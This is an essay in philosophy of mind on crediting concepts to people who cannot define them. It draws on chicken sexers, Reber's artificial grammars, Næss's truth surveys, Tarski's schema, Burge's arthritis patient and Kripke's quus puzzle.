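# Attributing concepts to those who cannot define them

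## Having a concept, defining it, and being credited with it

A concept is what a thinker uses to think of things as belonging to a kind, such as trees, sums or truths. Every concept has conditions of application, which must hold of a thing for the concept to be true of it. Most people cannot state these conditions for most of the concepts they use. They recognise a game or a lie without being able to define either, and nobody concludes that they lack the concepts. Some animals and machines also behave as though they had concepts, but observers disagree far more about whether they do. Philosophers of mind ask what entitles an observer to credit a person, an animal or a program with a concept, and psychologists and computer scientists have had to face the question too.

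The chicken sexer is a favourite example. Egg producers want to remove male chicks before paying to feed them, but the comb and other visible signs of sex appear only about a month after hatching. A professional sexer therefore opens the vent of a chick a few hours old, looks for about half a second at a bump the size of a pinhead, and sorts the bird by sex. Experts say they have no idea how they decide in many cases, Horsey (2002) reports in *The art of chicken sexing*. He quotes a sexer who recalled a colleague saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

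### What chicken sexers can and cannot say

In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what expert chick sexers see. They watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed about 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical region in 18 pictures of chicks' genitals. They noticed a simple difference in shape within the circles. A bump that sexers call the bead bulges outward in males and is flat or hollow in females.

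The two psychologists then tested whether this difference was enough to sort by. They asked 36 students and staff with no experience of the task to sort the pictures, nine male and nine female. Half of them then spent about a minute reading a one-page sheet on where to look and what shapes to look for, and everyone sorted the pictures again. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 84% in the instructed group and fell from 59.0% to 54.1% in the other, so repetition does not explain the gain. The two groups came from different universities, which is not ideal, but their initial accuracy was similar. Five professional sexers scored 72% on the same pictures.

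That last figure is a poor guide to how novices with a minute's reading would compare with professionals on the job. The pictures came from an article meant to illustrate rare and difficult types, and a sexer with a live bird can squeeze the bead and watch it change shape. The professionals reported that their best accuracy on the job averaged 99.4%, at 960 birds an hour. The pattern of errors is more informative. Before instruction, the pictures that novices found hard were mostly not the ones that professionals found hard (a correlation of .21), but afterwards the correlation was .82. The novices had started to make the experts' mistakes, which is good evidence that much of the experts' skill depends on the same contour.

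The interviews also partly contradict the legend, because the sexers could describe some of their method. They said that they looked at the bead, some described males as "round" and females as "pointy", and they spoke of matching a bird to one of many "types". None of them recalled seeing a simple diagram of the contrast in training, but when the researchers drew one for Carlson, he agreed that it was diagnostic. The sexers lacked a compact and complete statement of their cues, and for the rarest types there may not be one.

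The sexers could not say *how* they told a chick's sex, but they could say *what* they were telling. When they disagreed about a bird, they cut it open and looked at its sex organs, so they knew that the bead is only a sign of sex and that something else settles the matter. They also knew what follows from a chick's being male. Some put doubtful birds in with the males to hide possible mistakes, presumably because nobody would raise those birds and discover the mistakes. A person who could not say what "female" means, or what difference it makes whether a chick is female, would have a much weaker claim to the concept than someone who merely cannot describe the bead.

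Horsey points out that few people could say on what basis they classify something as a chair or a tiger. Their inability to answer is evidence of the limits of introspection, but it shows very little about how well they grasp the concept of a chair.

### Reber's letter strings

Experiments by the psychologist Arthur Reber, beginning in 1967, seemed to show that people can learn abstract rules they cannot state at all. *Synthetic Grammar Learning* (Perruchet and Pacteau, 1990) describes the standard procedure. The experimenter writes an artificial grammar, a set of rules about which letters may follow which. One such grammar uses only the letters M, R, T, V and X, and it permits MTTVRX and VXVT but not MVRTR. Participants study a list of permitted strings and then sort new strings into grammatical and ungrammatical ones. Most do better than chance, yet they cannot put the rules into words.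 Reber concluded that they had abstracted the grammar unconsciously.

These participants were less able to define their concept than the chicken sexers. Asked what makes a string grammatical, they could say only that it obeys rules they could not state. If Reber was right, they had still learned when the concept applies.

Perruchet and Pacteau doubted that the participants had learned the grammar and suggested that they might only have noticed which pairs of letters occur together. In one experiment, some participants studied 20 whole strings while others saw only the letter pairs that made up those strings, which were not enough to recover the full grammar. The two groups judged new strings equally well. Another experiment used ungrammatical strings built from legitimate pairs in the wrong places, so participants could detect them by knowing the grammar but not by knowing the pairs alone.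 Participants did extremely badly on these, though still better than chance. In a final experiment, a separate group tried to recognise the pairs, and the pairs they consciously recognised were enough to account for the usual level of success at judging strings.

A year later Dienes, Broadbent and Berry (1991), in *Implicit and Explicit Knowledge Bases in Artificial Grammar Learning*, found that the rules people offered when asked freely were not enough to explain their sorting, while their judgments about isolated parts of strings were. Free report is a poor measure of what someone knows because it misses knowledge that a more specific question brings out. More importantly, the knowledge Reber credited people with was mostly not what they were using, even though they had sorted the strings successfully and had been unable to state the rules. The small remainder in the misplaced-pairs experiment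 leaves room for some knowledge of position, but nothing like the whole grammar.

### The Socratic demand

A much older line of thought would deny even the chicken sexers their knowledge unless they could produce a definition. In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Euthyphro is about to prosecute his own father for murder and insists that this is pious. According to Cohen's *Socrates on the Definition of Piety*, Socrates wonders whether Euthyphro's knowledge of piety is good enough to guarantee that he is not acting impiously, and the search for a definition begins. In the *Hippias Major*, Socrates reports that someone has asked how he himself can know which speeches are beautiful when he cannot say what the beautiful is.

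In 1966 the philosopher Peter Geach called this way of arguing the Socratic fallacy. *The Socratic Fallacy and the Epistemological Priority of Definitional Knowledge* (Wolfsdorf 2004) quotes the two assumptions Geach found in it. The first is that if you know you are correctly applying a term "T", you must be able to give a general criterion for a thing's being T. The second is that giving examples is no use in trying to arrive at the meaning of "T". Geach replied that people express much of what they know in words they could not define, and that examples may teach more than a definition does. He also argued that two people who agree on examples can look for a criterion that fits them, and two people who agree on a criterion can use it to test examples. If they may rely on neither, they cannot tell whether they mean the same thing by the word.

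Scholars still dispute whether Socrates committed the Socratic fallacy. Thomas Brickhouse and Nicholas Smith hold that he requires a definition only of someone who claims to judge cases in general, so a layman may know a few instances without one. Wolfsdorf thinks the text counts against this reading. The questioner in the *Hippias Major* is Socrates himself, and he goes home angry at his own ignorance, which would be odd if he thought he knew the ordinary cases he had been discussing. Prior (1998), in *Plato and the "Socratic Fallacy"*, accepts that Plato held the principle that knowing instances requires a definition, but denies that it is a fallacy, because Plato's word for knowledge, *episteme*, applies only where the knower can give an explanation. Someone without a definition would then lack *episteme* about examples, but could still use them to look for one.

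In *Explorations in Ancient and Modern Philosophy Volume 2*, Burnyeat distinguishes ordinary command of a word from the philosophical clarity that a definition brings. In the *Theaetetus*, Socrates argues that someone who does not know what knowledge is does not understand "carpentry" either. The argument works only because everyone present already has ordinary command of "carpentry" and can paraphrase it as knowledge of making things in wood. The dialogue's method also depends on this kind of command. When Theaetetus proposes that knowledge is true belief, Socrates describes a jury that reaches the right verdict without knowing, and Theaetetus admits that the case refutes him. To see that, he needed some grasp of knowledge that his failed definition did not supply. So being able to define a concept cannot be a condition on having it, though it may be a standard for expertise.

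### Three questions and two senses of "has the concept"

Arguments about definition tend to run together three questions:

- What does having a concept consist in?
- When does an observer have good enough evidence to say that someone has it?
- What may the subject claim about their own understanding?

Someone may have a concept, and others may have good reason to credit them with it, even if they cannot define it. One hatchery in the 1960s paid its chick sexers a cent for each correctly sorted bird and charged them 35 cents for each error. Its owners had excellent warrant for crediting a sexer with the skill, meaning that they were entitled to that judgment even though later evidence could overturn it. They needed neither a theory of what the skill consisted in nor the sexer's own account of it, which might well be wrong. Horsey compares this to reading. In experiments that asked "Is it a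 flower?", readers often accepted the word "rows", which sounds like "rose". This is evidence that they were converting letters into sounds without noticing, although most people have the impression that they take in whole words at a glance.

Philosophers disagree widely about what it is to have a concept. For Jerry Fodor, having the concept of a table requires only being able to think about tables as such, a view McGinn quotes and attacks in *Fodor on Concept Possession*. Wilfrid Sellars required more. On his view, as Brandom explains it in *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, a reliable response to something visible applies a concept only if it commits the speaker to a content that can serve as a reason for other claims and can itself need reasons. A thermostat responds reliably to cold but infers nothing from the room's being cold, so on this view it does not apply a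 concept.

Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "has the concept of Fs". Siebel (2005), in *A puzzle about concept possession*, starts from the truism that nobody can believe or wonder something without having the concepts involved. Since people plainly have beliefs about things they barely understand, many theories of concept possession require too much. Siebel's solution is to distinguish a weak sense of the phrase, which is the one in the truism, from a strong sense closer to "knows what Fs are". Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, draw a similar distinction, using themselves as an example. They have the concept of an extremal black hole, since they can write about such things, but the physicists who study extremal black holes have mastered it. On their account, even mastery need not include a definition, since someone can understand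 addition without being able to articulate the procedure they follow.

Recognizing the ambiguity lets us reject the inference from "she cannot explain what Fs are" to "she has no thoughts about Fs". She can have the concept even if her conception of it, meaning her beliefs about what it covers, is incomplete or mistaken. Part of the dispute remains, since Sellars would deny that the thermostat has the concept of cold even in the weak sense.

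### What an observer can look for

An observer cannot inspect possession directly and has to go by what the subject can do. Five abilities matter most, here in rough order of difficulty:

1. Discriminating: responding differently to things that fall under the concept and things that do not.
2. Extending the discrimination to new cases, unlike the ones used in training.
3. Drawing inferences from the concept's applying, and acting on them.
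4. Correcting one's own errors, which the philosopher Colin Allen made a criterion for attributing concepts to animals.
5. Stating the conditions of application.

Meeting a higher criterion in this order does not guarantee meeting the lower ones. A beginner can read in a bird book that the marsh tit lacks the willow tit's wing patch, repeat it, and still fail to tell the two birds apart in a hedge. None of the five alone proves that a subject has the concept, because each can be explained without it. A subject may discriminate by some feature that merely accompanies the category. Success with new cases may come from their resemblance to remembered ones, as the psychologist Lee Brooks proposed for Reber's results. A child who says that one and one make two may have memorised the sentence.

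How strongly a success supports crediting someone with a concept therefore depends on which of these rival explanations the observer has ruled out, and a higher score does not rule them out. If Reber's participants had sorted more of his original strings, and sorted them more accurately, the results would still have fitted knowledge of letter pairs as well as knowledge of the grammar. The strings with misplaced pairs were informative because the two explanations predicted different answers to them.

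The same test applies to the chicken sexers. Suppose a hatchery hired someone who had never heard of sex in birds and told him to put round bumps on the left and pointy ones on the right. He might sort very well, but his sorting would give no reason to credit him with the concept of a female chick. The professionals' accuracy alone gives no better reason to credit them with it. But they also cut open a disputed bird to see who was right, and re-sorted a whole batch when they came to doubt their judgment. This conduct rules out the rival explanation that they were only sorting bumps by shape. Observers rarely bother to check for such conduct in adult speakers, because a lifetime of ordinary talk has already ruled out most rival explanations. They have no such history with a pigeon or a computer program, though defenders of Daniel Dennett's intentional stance might argue that it is enough to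 predict a system successfully by treating it as a rational agent.

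## People who use the word "true" but cannot define it

Adults call things true every day, but very few have tried to say what truth is. In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss got 300 people to try. Philosophers of the time often reported what "the man in the street" believed about truth, and Næss wondered how they knew. He wrote that perhaps some had asked their wives or assistants, but he saw very little evidence of it.

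### What Næss asked and what he heard

None of the 300 people interviewed was a professional philosopher. Ulatowski lists some of the questions in *Ordinary Truth in Tarski and Næss*. Interviewers asked for an example of something true, when people spoke of "the truth", and how to define "something is true". They also asked what, if anything, all true things have in common. To avoid leading the conversation, the interviewers were novices on the subject themselves and often let people associate freely.

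Of the subjects, 94% believed that true things have something in common. A 22-year-old medical student was mostly silent when asked about this common characteristic, and at one point asked whether it mattered who was telling the truth. A 36-year-old barrister proposed that truth is agreement between something he has thought and the results of observation. He then wondered how anyone could establish such agreement, and suspected that one could write 1,000 pages on the matter before making a real start.

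In *Truth Conceived by Not Professional Philosophers* (1938), Næss sorted the answers by looking for formulations that resembled the definitions in philosophical books, and examined how people's choices varied with their age and education. To count the answers, he had to take them out of context and treat them as answers to one question, which he admitted they were not. The philosophers' definitions posed the same problem, since some defined true beliefs and others the word "true". Næss guessed that he might need 1,500 or even 2,500 people to collect 300 definitions of exactly the same thing, so his percentages are rough.

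Asay reports in *Arne Næss's Experiments in Truth* that every theory of truth philosophers discussed turned up among Næss's interviewees, and that none had a majority. According to Ulatowski, only 7% accepted "agreement with reality" as a description of truth and 5% accepted "agreement with fact". Næss concluded that it was "nonsensical" to speak of *the* common-sense view. He also remarked that he had never heard a non-philosopher offer anything like a definition of truth unless urged to, so the interviews may have created some of the theories they recorded.

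Næss judged whether these people understood the questions by a criterion he himself called very superficial, which was whether they arrived at formulations much like the philosophers' own. By that criterion, one could say that all but a few of those aged 13 or more understood. He asked anyone who thought "real" understanding was missing whether philosophers "really" understand, and if so, by what criterion. He also asked by what procedure one could tell real understanding from the kind he had found.

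Anyone who makes a correct definition the criterion for having the concept of truth will find the challenge to philosophers hard to answer, because philosophers have never agreed on a definition. But Næss's own criterion is not good either. A person could repeat a philosophical phrase about truth without being able to use the word "true". The medical student produced no such phrase, but presumably knew what it was for a diagnosis to be true. It would be better to look at how people use "true" when nobody is asking them to define it.

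### Many definitions, one concept?

Næss took his results to show that people do not all mean the same thing by "true". Asay objects that this confuses a concept with a conception. Two people may have the same concept of truth and hold different theories about it, just as philosophers do. If people with different theories of truth always had different concepts of it, then philosophers who seem to have disagreed about truth for a century would have been talking about different things.

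Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski read the results more boldly, writing that Næss found a wide array of truth "notions", which could mean either concepts or conceptions. In his own paper, Ulatowski infers from the absence of a dominant folk theory that there is no single folk concept. Asay is right that this does not follow, but his argument does not prove that the 300 people shared a concept. He admits that they might have been giving compatible accounts of different concepts.

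One way to find out is to ask people about cases that their definitions get wrong. Suppose someone defines truth as what observation has confirmed, and we ask her whether it was true, before anyone had looked, that the Moon has a far side. If she says that of course it was, and sees that this is a problem for her definition, then she had a poor theory of the concept that the rest of us use. If she says that it became true only when a spacecraft took photographs, and keeps talking that way, we have some reason to think that she means something else by "true". We cannot tell which is the case from the definitions Næss collected alone.

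His later work comes closer to doing so. In 1953 he gave 129 students in Oslo groups of sentences and asked which ones expressed the same assertion. They were to treat two sentences as different if they could imagine circumstances in which they would accept one and reject the other. One sentence stated that the University Library had at least one copy of the Bible. Of those who answered, 87% judged that putting "It is true that" in front of this sentence did not change what it asserted. Only 10% judged the same of "It is extremely probable that".

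The students also equated "true" with "perfectly certain" in 91% of cases, but only 7% equated them in the negative version of the question, so they probably had not simply confused truth with certainty. Asay's explanation, which seems plausible, is that they were judging when they would be entitled to assert each sentence, and thought they should be certain of something before asserting it. If so, they could tell "not true" from "not certain" quite reliably, and asking them for definitions might not have revealed this.

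Barnard and Ulatowski put more weight on Næss's question about Darwin's theory of selection. Only 44% of the students equated the theory with the statement that it is true, and Barnard and Ulatowski took this as support for the view that truth is not the same thing in all its applications. But Næss had only told the students to imagine a formulation of the theory, and he later complained that the wording had caused misunderstanding. When Barnard and Ulatowski repeated the study in 2019 with better wording, agreement was 94.2% for the Bible sentence and 80.9% for Darwin. The difference is still statistically significant but far smaller than the original one, and four out of five people treated the two cases alike.

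Other surveys have also found variation. Barnard and Ulatowski reported in 2013 that answers to questions about truth differed by gender. In *Is there a Commonsense Semantic Conception of Truth?* (2018), Ulatowski argues that people accept "'*p*' is true if and only if *p*" more readily for some kinds of statement than for others. Asay replies that the 1953 data, at least, cannot show this, because Næss asked whether two sentences make the same assertion. "Snow is white" is about snow and "'Snow is white' is true" is about a sentence, so someone can deny that they make the same assertion and still hold that if either is true, so is the other.

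### Tarski's schema and his theorem

The formula in that dispute comes from the logician Alfred Tarski. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, starts from an example:

"Snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white.

In the sentence "'Snow is white' is true if, and only if, snow is white", the quotation marks on the left form a name for a sentence, and the right side is that sentence itself, which is about snow. The general schema is "*X* is true if, and only if, *p*", where any sentence can replace *p* and a name of that sentence replaces *X*. Tarski called each instance a partial definition, which explains what the truth of one sentence consists in, and he required an adequate definition of truth to imply all of them. He did not offer the schema itself as a definition.

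Næss tried an informal version of the formula on some of his subjects, and several were unimpressed. One complained, "It says truth is truth!" and another thought it was circular. These are reasonable objections to a definition, but they are also good evidence of understanding, because the formula can only sound circular to someone who already treats "'*p*' is true" and "*p*" as equivalent. Tarski himself cited a group in which only 15% agreed that "true" means "agreeing with reality", while 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. Ulatowski, who quotes the passage, warns that accepting one such sentence is not the same as accepting a general theory. That seems right, but a person can have the concept of truth without having a theory of it.

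Trouble arises when a language can apply the word "true" to its own sentences. Let *s* be a name for the sentence "*s* is not true". Then:

1. By the schema, "*s* is not true" is true if and only if *s* is not true.
2. But "*s* is not true" is the very sentence that *s* names.
3. So *s* is true if and only if *s* is not true, which is a contradiction.

Tarski attributed the liar paradox to languages that contain both names for their own sentences and a word "true" that applies to them. Such a language is inconsistent if the ordinary laws of logic hold in it and every instance of the T-schema is assertible. He proposed defining truth for one language in another, richer language. According to Tarski's undefinability theorem, if a consistent formal language can express elementary arithmetic and obeys classical logic, no formula in it defines truth for all its own sentences, because such a formula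 could be used to construct the liar sentence.

Tarski defined truth for particular formal languages, so the theorem does not show that truth cannot be defined. According to Davidson (1996), in *The Folly of Trying to Define Truth*, the proof rules out, on plausible assumptions, a single definition of "true in *L*" that works for every language *L*. The theorem also does not explain the medical student's silence, which had nothing to do with arithmetic. It only means that someone who insists on one formula for all languages is asking the student for something no logician could give either.

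The American philosopher Donald Davidson had a different reason for thinking that truth is too basic to define. Philosophers since Plato, he observes, have tried to define one fundamental concept at a time while pretending to have no difficulty with the others, for example by taking truth for granted when they puzzle over knowledge. He thinks that truth, belief, cause and a few others are the most elementary concepts we have, and that without them we might have none, so we should not expect to find simpler concepts to define them with. The argument is not conclusive, because truth might be indispensable and still be definable in terms of equally indispensable concepts. But it explains why so many clever people have failed to define truth. Davidson believes that we learn more by tracing how truth is connected with belief, desire and action than by trying to define it.

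Paul Horwich thinks the uncontroversial instances of "the proposition that *p* is true if and only if *p*" exhaust the content of the concept of truth. Davidson replies that Horwich has not explained how the same words can work both inside the name of a proposition and as an ordinary sentence. He also doubts that one can explain what understanding a sentence involves without already relying on truth. They disagree about what the concept consists in, but neither would require Næss's subjects to define it, and both could accept the evidence of a simple test.

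### Testing for the concept without asking for a definition

Suppose Ingrid says she has no idea what truth is, and an observer wants to know whether she has the concept anyway. The observer needs to ask her about sentences for which her answer would depend on what she means by "true". Asking whether "Snow is white" is true would not help much, because she would say yes even if she used "true" to mean "certain" or "what everyone says".

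He puts a closed jar of coins on the table, says, "The number of coins in this jar is even," and asks Ingrid whether that is true. She says that she doesn't know. He asks whether it could be true even though nobody has counted, and she says that of course it could. Someone who meant "certain" by "true" should have said that the sentence was not true, because nobody was certain of it. They count 46 coins, and Ingrid agrees that the sentence was already true before they counted.

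Next he asks about her sister, who told her in good faith that the last ferry left at 11:40, when it left at 11:10. Ingrid says that this wasn't true, although both sisters had believed it, so she doesn't call something true just because someone she trusts sincerely says it. Finally he hands her a sealed envelope and tells her that the sentence inside is true. She opens it, reads "The lift is broken", and takes the stairs.

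Ingrid has never stated Tarski's schema, but her reasoning fits it in both directions. She inferred the truth of a sentence from the number of coins, and the state of the lift from the truth of a sentence. The sentences were new to her, and what she learned affected what she did. A few questions cannot rule out every odd thing she might mean by "true", but they rule out the most likely ones, which a definition would not have done.

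A wrong answer would have been harder to interpret. If there had been 47 coins and Ingrid had still called the sentence true, she might have misunderstood either "true" or "even". The test works only if she and the observer mean the same thing by the other words. For this reason, Davidson thinks an observer has to work out what a speaker means, believes and wants all together. The possibility of such a misunderstanding also raises the question of what to say about someone who does misunderstand an ordinary word.

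### The patient with arthritis in his thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, imagines a patient who knows quite a lot about arthritis. He correctly thinks that he has had it for years, that it hurts more in his wrists and fingers than in his ankles, and that it is better to have than cancer of the liver. He also thinks that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The patient is surprised, but he gives up the belief and asks what might be wrong with his thigh.

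We would naturally say that he had a false belief about arthritis, and so that he had the concept, although he would have defined it wrongly. Burge then imagines the same man, with the same bodily history and experiences, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh. There the word does not mean arthritis, and Burge concludes that the man has no beliefs about arthritis. Since nothing inside him is different, the contents of his thoughts must depend partly on the people around him.

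Silva Filho's *Entendimento incompleto e racionalidade* quotes Burge's later remark that he found such cases by noticing how many words he himself used without fully understanding them. The usual explanation of how people can use words this way is deference. The patient uses "arthritis" as a word of a common language and lets people who know more correct him.

Davidson disagreed with Burge. According to Jackman's *Individualism and Interpretation*, Davidson held that the patient and the doctor mean different things by "arthritis", and that when the patient accepts the doctor's correction, he changes what he means to make communication easier. On this reading, the patient's original belief was true. Davidson also complained that Burge's approach brings in "an elitist norm", on which people with less education do not know what they mean.

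Jackman replies that Davidson's own principles support Burge here. Davidson accepts that other people's usage matters when the speaker intends them to understand him in the ordinary way, and a man who consults a doctor about his arthritis almost certainly intends this. If somebody insists on calling stools "chairs" after we have pointed out the oddity, we should conclude that he means something else by "chair". The patient, however, gives up his usage when the doctor corrects him. If he had merely learned a new way to use a word, he could have gone on believing that his thigh had the same disease as his fingers. Instead he wonders what is wrong with his thigh, which suggests that he has changed his mind about it.

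This support for Burge is limited, because deference can depend on the occasion. Jackman points out that when the same man complains to his brother that the cold makes his arthritis worse, he may just mean the pains in his knuckles and thigh. An observer who heard only that complaint would have much weaker grounds for attributing the medical concept to him.

Åsa Wikforss also objects, doubting that the patient has made a conceptual mistake. Experts sometimes revise their definitions, and future doctors might discover that arthritis can affect ligaments too. Perhaps Burge's two communities have the same concept but different theories of one disease. Sawyer (2003), in *Conceptual Errors and Social Externalism*, answers that this confuses what the people in the story could know with what is true in it. Burge stipulates that "arthritis" applies only to ailments of the joints.

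Sawyer also points to a later example of Burge's that does not depend on misunderstanding a word. A man can recognise sofas and knows what people ordinarily say about them, but he begins to suspect that they are really works of art or religious objects, and proposes sensible ways to find out. He fully grasps the concept but has a bad theory of sofas, whereas someone who calls a large armchair a sofa misapplies the concept itself. Most of Næss's interviewees were probably more like the man with the strange theory. They defined truth in many ways, but nothing suggests that they had trouble with the word outside the interview.

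### Must one understand a concept fully to have it?

The British philosopher Christopher Peacocke held in the 1990s that having a concept requires fully understanding it, which would mean that Burge's patient does not have the concept of arthritis. Verdejo's *Fully Understanding Concept Possession* (2018) sets out the argument for this position. If a concept is distinguished from all others by what a thinker must understand in order to have it, then partial understanding cannot be enough. Someone who knows only that a sofa is an upholstered seat with a back knows nothing that separates sofas from armchairs, so this knowledge cannot give him the concept of a sofa in particular.

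Peacocke answered Burge by distinguishing the conditions for having a concept from the conditions for correctly saying that someone believes something. On his view, it may be correct to say that the patient believes he has arthritis in his thigh, because he uses the word and defers to those who know what it means, even though he lacks the concept. Verdejo finds this unsatisfactory. If the report is true, the patient is thinking of his ailment in some way, and it is hard to see how else he could be thinking of it than as arthritis.

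He also argues that the requirement would deny concepts to far too many people. John Dalton, the founder of modern atomic theory, thought that atoms were indivisible. If that mistake meant that he lacked our concept of an atom, we could not disagree with him about whether atoms can be divided. Many people do not know that sponges are animals, and it would be strange to conclude that only biologists have the concept of an animal. Everyone else would then have a private concept to match their mistakes, and people would keep misunderstanding each other when they talked about animals. Peacocke seems to allow in his later writings that partial understanding can be enough to have a concept.

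These replies are persuasive, but as Verdejo acknowledges, they leave open how much error is compatible with having a concept, and nobody has a general answer. Part of the disagreement may also come from the two senses of "has the concept" that Siebel distinguished, since Peacocke's requirement is much more plausible for knowing what arthritis is than for being able to think about it.

Deference can explain how the patient thinks about arthritis, because his doctor knows what arthritis is, but it cannot explain in the same way how the medical student thinks about truth. Experts asked for a definition would have been as divided as Næss's other subjects, and if Davidson is right, they could never have given him one. Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, argues that people can think with concepts that no one fully grasps, without deferring to anyone. In his view, the thinker must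 be subject to the concept's standard but need not be able to meet it. The student could be subject to the standard of truth without being able to put it into words. He would show that he recognised it if he saw the test results after making a diagnosis and admitted that what he had told the patient was not true.

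## How others judge that Jones can add, and how Jones judges it himself

Ingrid's answers about the jar of coins ruled out the most likely of the odd things she might have meant by "true", but others remained possible. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asked what could rule them all out. He drew the problem from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work and illustrated it with addition. Nobody disputes the answers in addition, so if it is still hard to say what makes Jones mean addition by "plus", the difficulty is not due to a vague concept.

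### A sum Jones has never done

Suppose that Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (If he has, we can pick a larger one, since he has done only finitely many sums.) Someone asks him for 68 + 57, and he says 125. A sceptic then tells him that if he wants to go on using "plus" as he used it before, he should say 5. According to the sceptic, Jones has always meant a different function, which Kripke calls quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* gives the definition:

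- *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57
- *x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

Kripke's sceptic accepts that 68 and 57 make 125, but asks what fact about Jones made his word "plus" stand for addition. Kripke agrees that the suggestion that Jones meant something else is wild and no doubt false, but if it is false, something about Jones should make it false. To help Jones find that fact, the sceptic grants him perfect recall of everything he has ever said, done or thought. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, takes this concession to show that the puzzle is not about evidence. Someone who doubted whether we could know what Jones means would say that some of the facts are out of our reach, but Kripke's sceptic grants access to all of them and says that none is the fact that Jones means addition.

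Jones's past answers are no help, because every one of them is also the right answer for quus. He might reply that he was disposed to say 125 all along, and would have said it if anyone had asked. That takes care of quus as defined above, but Jones has only so much time and so much brain. The sceptic can choose another function, one that matches addition for every pair of numbers Jones could get through in his life and gives 5 for the rest. Jones's dispositions fit that function as well as they fit addition. (W. V. Quine had already raised a similar problem about translating a foreign language.)

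The philosopher Simon Blackburn thinks ordinary dispositions extend to situations that will never arise. A fragile glass would break if something struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay long before it got there. Jones may likewise be disposed to give the sum of numbers he will never reach. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reports Boghossian's answer. The glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same sort of glass, whereas Jones might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. With a brain like that he would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that Jones, as he is, has the potential to be world champion.

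Dispositions also include bad habits. A man who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If he means whatever function his answers fit, he is right every time, though we would like to say that he is adding and getting it wrong. Kripke thought that nearly all the objections to explaining meaning by dispositions came down to one. If Jones means addition, then he *should* answer 125 to 68 + 57, and a fact about what he *would* answer does not seem to be the right kind of fact to imply that.

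Perhaps, though, Jones never relied on examples but learned a rule he can state: to add *x* and *y*, count out *x* marbles, count out *y* marbles, push the two heaps together and count the lot. The sceptic asks what Jones meant by "count". Jones may have meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless someone made the heap by joining two others, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles. In that case the answer is 5. If Jones has never joined heaps that large, his past counting fits both meanings. He can explain "count" with another rule, but the sceptic will ask the same question about the words in that rule.

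This regress is a problem for the view that understanding a concept consists in being able to state its conditions of application. A statement of the conditions can guide only someone who already understands the words in it, so understanding has to start somewhere else. Geach objected to Socrates that people know many things they cannot define. The case of the marbles suggests the stronger claim that even a person with a perfect definition relies on an understanding that the definition did not give him. Likewise, if Jones recites the rule about marbles, his neighbour Smith learns what Jones means by "plus" only if Smith is already right about what Jones means by "count".

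Kripke also considers whether meaning addition by "plus" could be a special feeling that comes with the word, but he argues that such a feeling would be no more help than a headache in deciding how to answer 68 + 57. Another possibility is that meaning addition is a mental state of its own kind, which can't be explained in other terms. Kripke admits that this reply may be irrefutable but calls it "desperate", because he finds it mysterious how a state of a finite mind could settle the answers to infinitely many sums.

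### When Jones may say it, and when Smith may

Kripke rejects the conclusion that nobody means anything, calling it "insane and intolerable". He avoids it by dropping the assumption that "Jones means addition by 'plus'" needs a fact to make it true. Instead of truth conditions, he gives the sentence assertibility conditions, under which people may justifiably say it, and asks what use people have for saying it. Philosophers call this the sceptical solution because it concedes to the sceptic that there is no such fact. They often credit it to "Kripke's Wittgenstein", because Kripke did not claim it as his own view and many scholars doubt that it was Wittgenstein's.

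Kripke's conditions for Jones are different from his conditions for Smith:

| | Jones: "I mean addition by 'plus'" | Smith: "Jones means addition by 'plus'" |
|---|---|---|
| May say it when | he feels confident that he can go on to give correct answers in new cases | Jones's answers agree often enough with those Smith would give, and his mistakes look like mistakes in adding |
| Evidence needed | none | some of Jones's answers |
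| Should take it back when | others correct him and he cannot answer them | Jones's answers keep turning out bizarre |

Smith can still judge that Jones adds if Jones answers 115 to 68 + 57, since he has probably forgotten to carry. An answer of 5 would not look like a mistake in adding at all. The judgment is useful because Smith wants to know whether he can rely on Jones. Miller (2020), for example, remarks in *What is the Sceptical Solution?* that one should be careful about lending money to someone who means quaddition.

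Both judgments are provisional, but only Smith's rests on evidence. Smith needs to have heard some of Jones's answers, or at least have some reason to expect particular ones. Jones does not need to have observed his own answers, and it would be very odd for him to infer from them that he means addition.

Kripke also argues that Jones can get it wrong only if there are other people. Miller explains this by comparing "Jones means addition" with "It seems to Jones that he means addition". If Jones has lived alone since birth, the only justification for either sentence is his confidence that he knows how to go on, so there is no difference between being right and seeming right. Once Jones lives among other people, the second sentence still depends on his confidence, but the first depends on whether he is inclined to answer as they do, so one can be justified when the other is not.

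Kripke rejects the theory that the sum of two numbers is by definition whatever most people say it is. That theory would be another attempt to find the fact that makes Jones mean addition, and the sceptic could ask which function the whole community has been computing. In effect, Kripke answers two of the questions about concepts: what counts as good evidence that Jones has one, and what Jones may say of himself. He refuses to say what having one consists in.

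### Why Jones needs no evidence

Kripke treats Jones's confidence as a brute fact. Others have tried to explain why we take a person's word for what he means. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, compares meaning with intending. A landowner intends to prosecute anyone who trespasses on his land. He has not thought about each possible trespasser, but the intention covers them all. He can say what he intends without inferring it from his behaviour, or even from the thoughts that have gone through his head, and the question "How do you know?" would puzzle him. So mental states that cover endless cases, and that their owners know about directly, are ordinary.

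In Wright's view, Jones can therefore answer the sceptic simply by remembering what he meant. The sceptic insists that Jones derive what he meant from other kinds of facts. Suppose Jones says that he saw rain yesterday, and a sceptic forbids him to rely on any knowledge of what he perceived. Jones could then cite only damp ground, weather reports and his present impression of remembering, none of which proves that he saw anything. The same method could show that nobody has ever perceived anything, so it is probably flawed.

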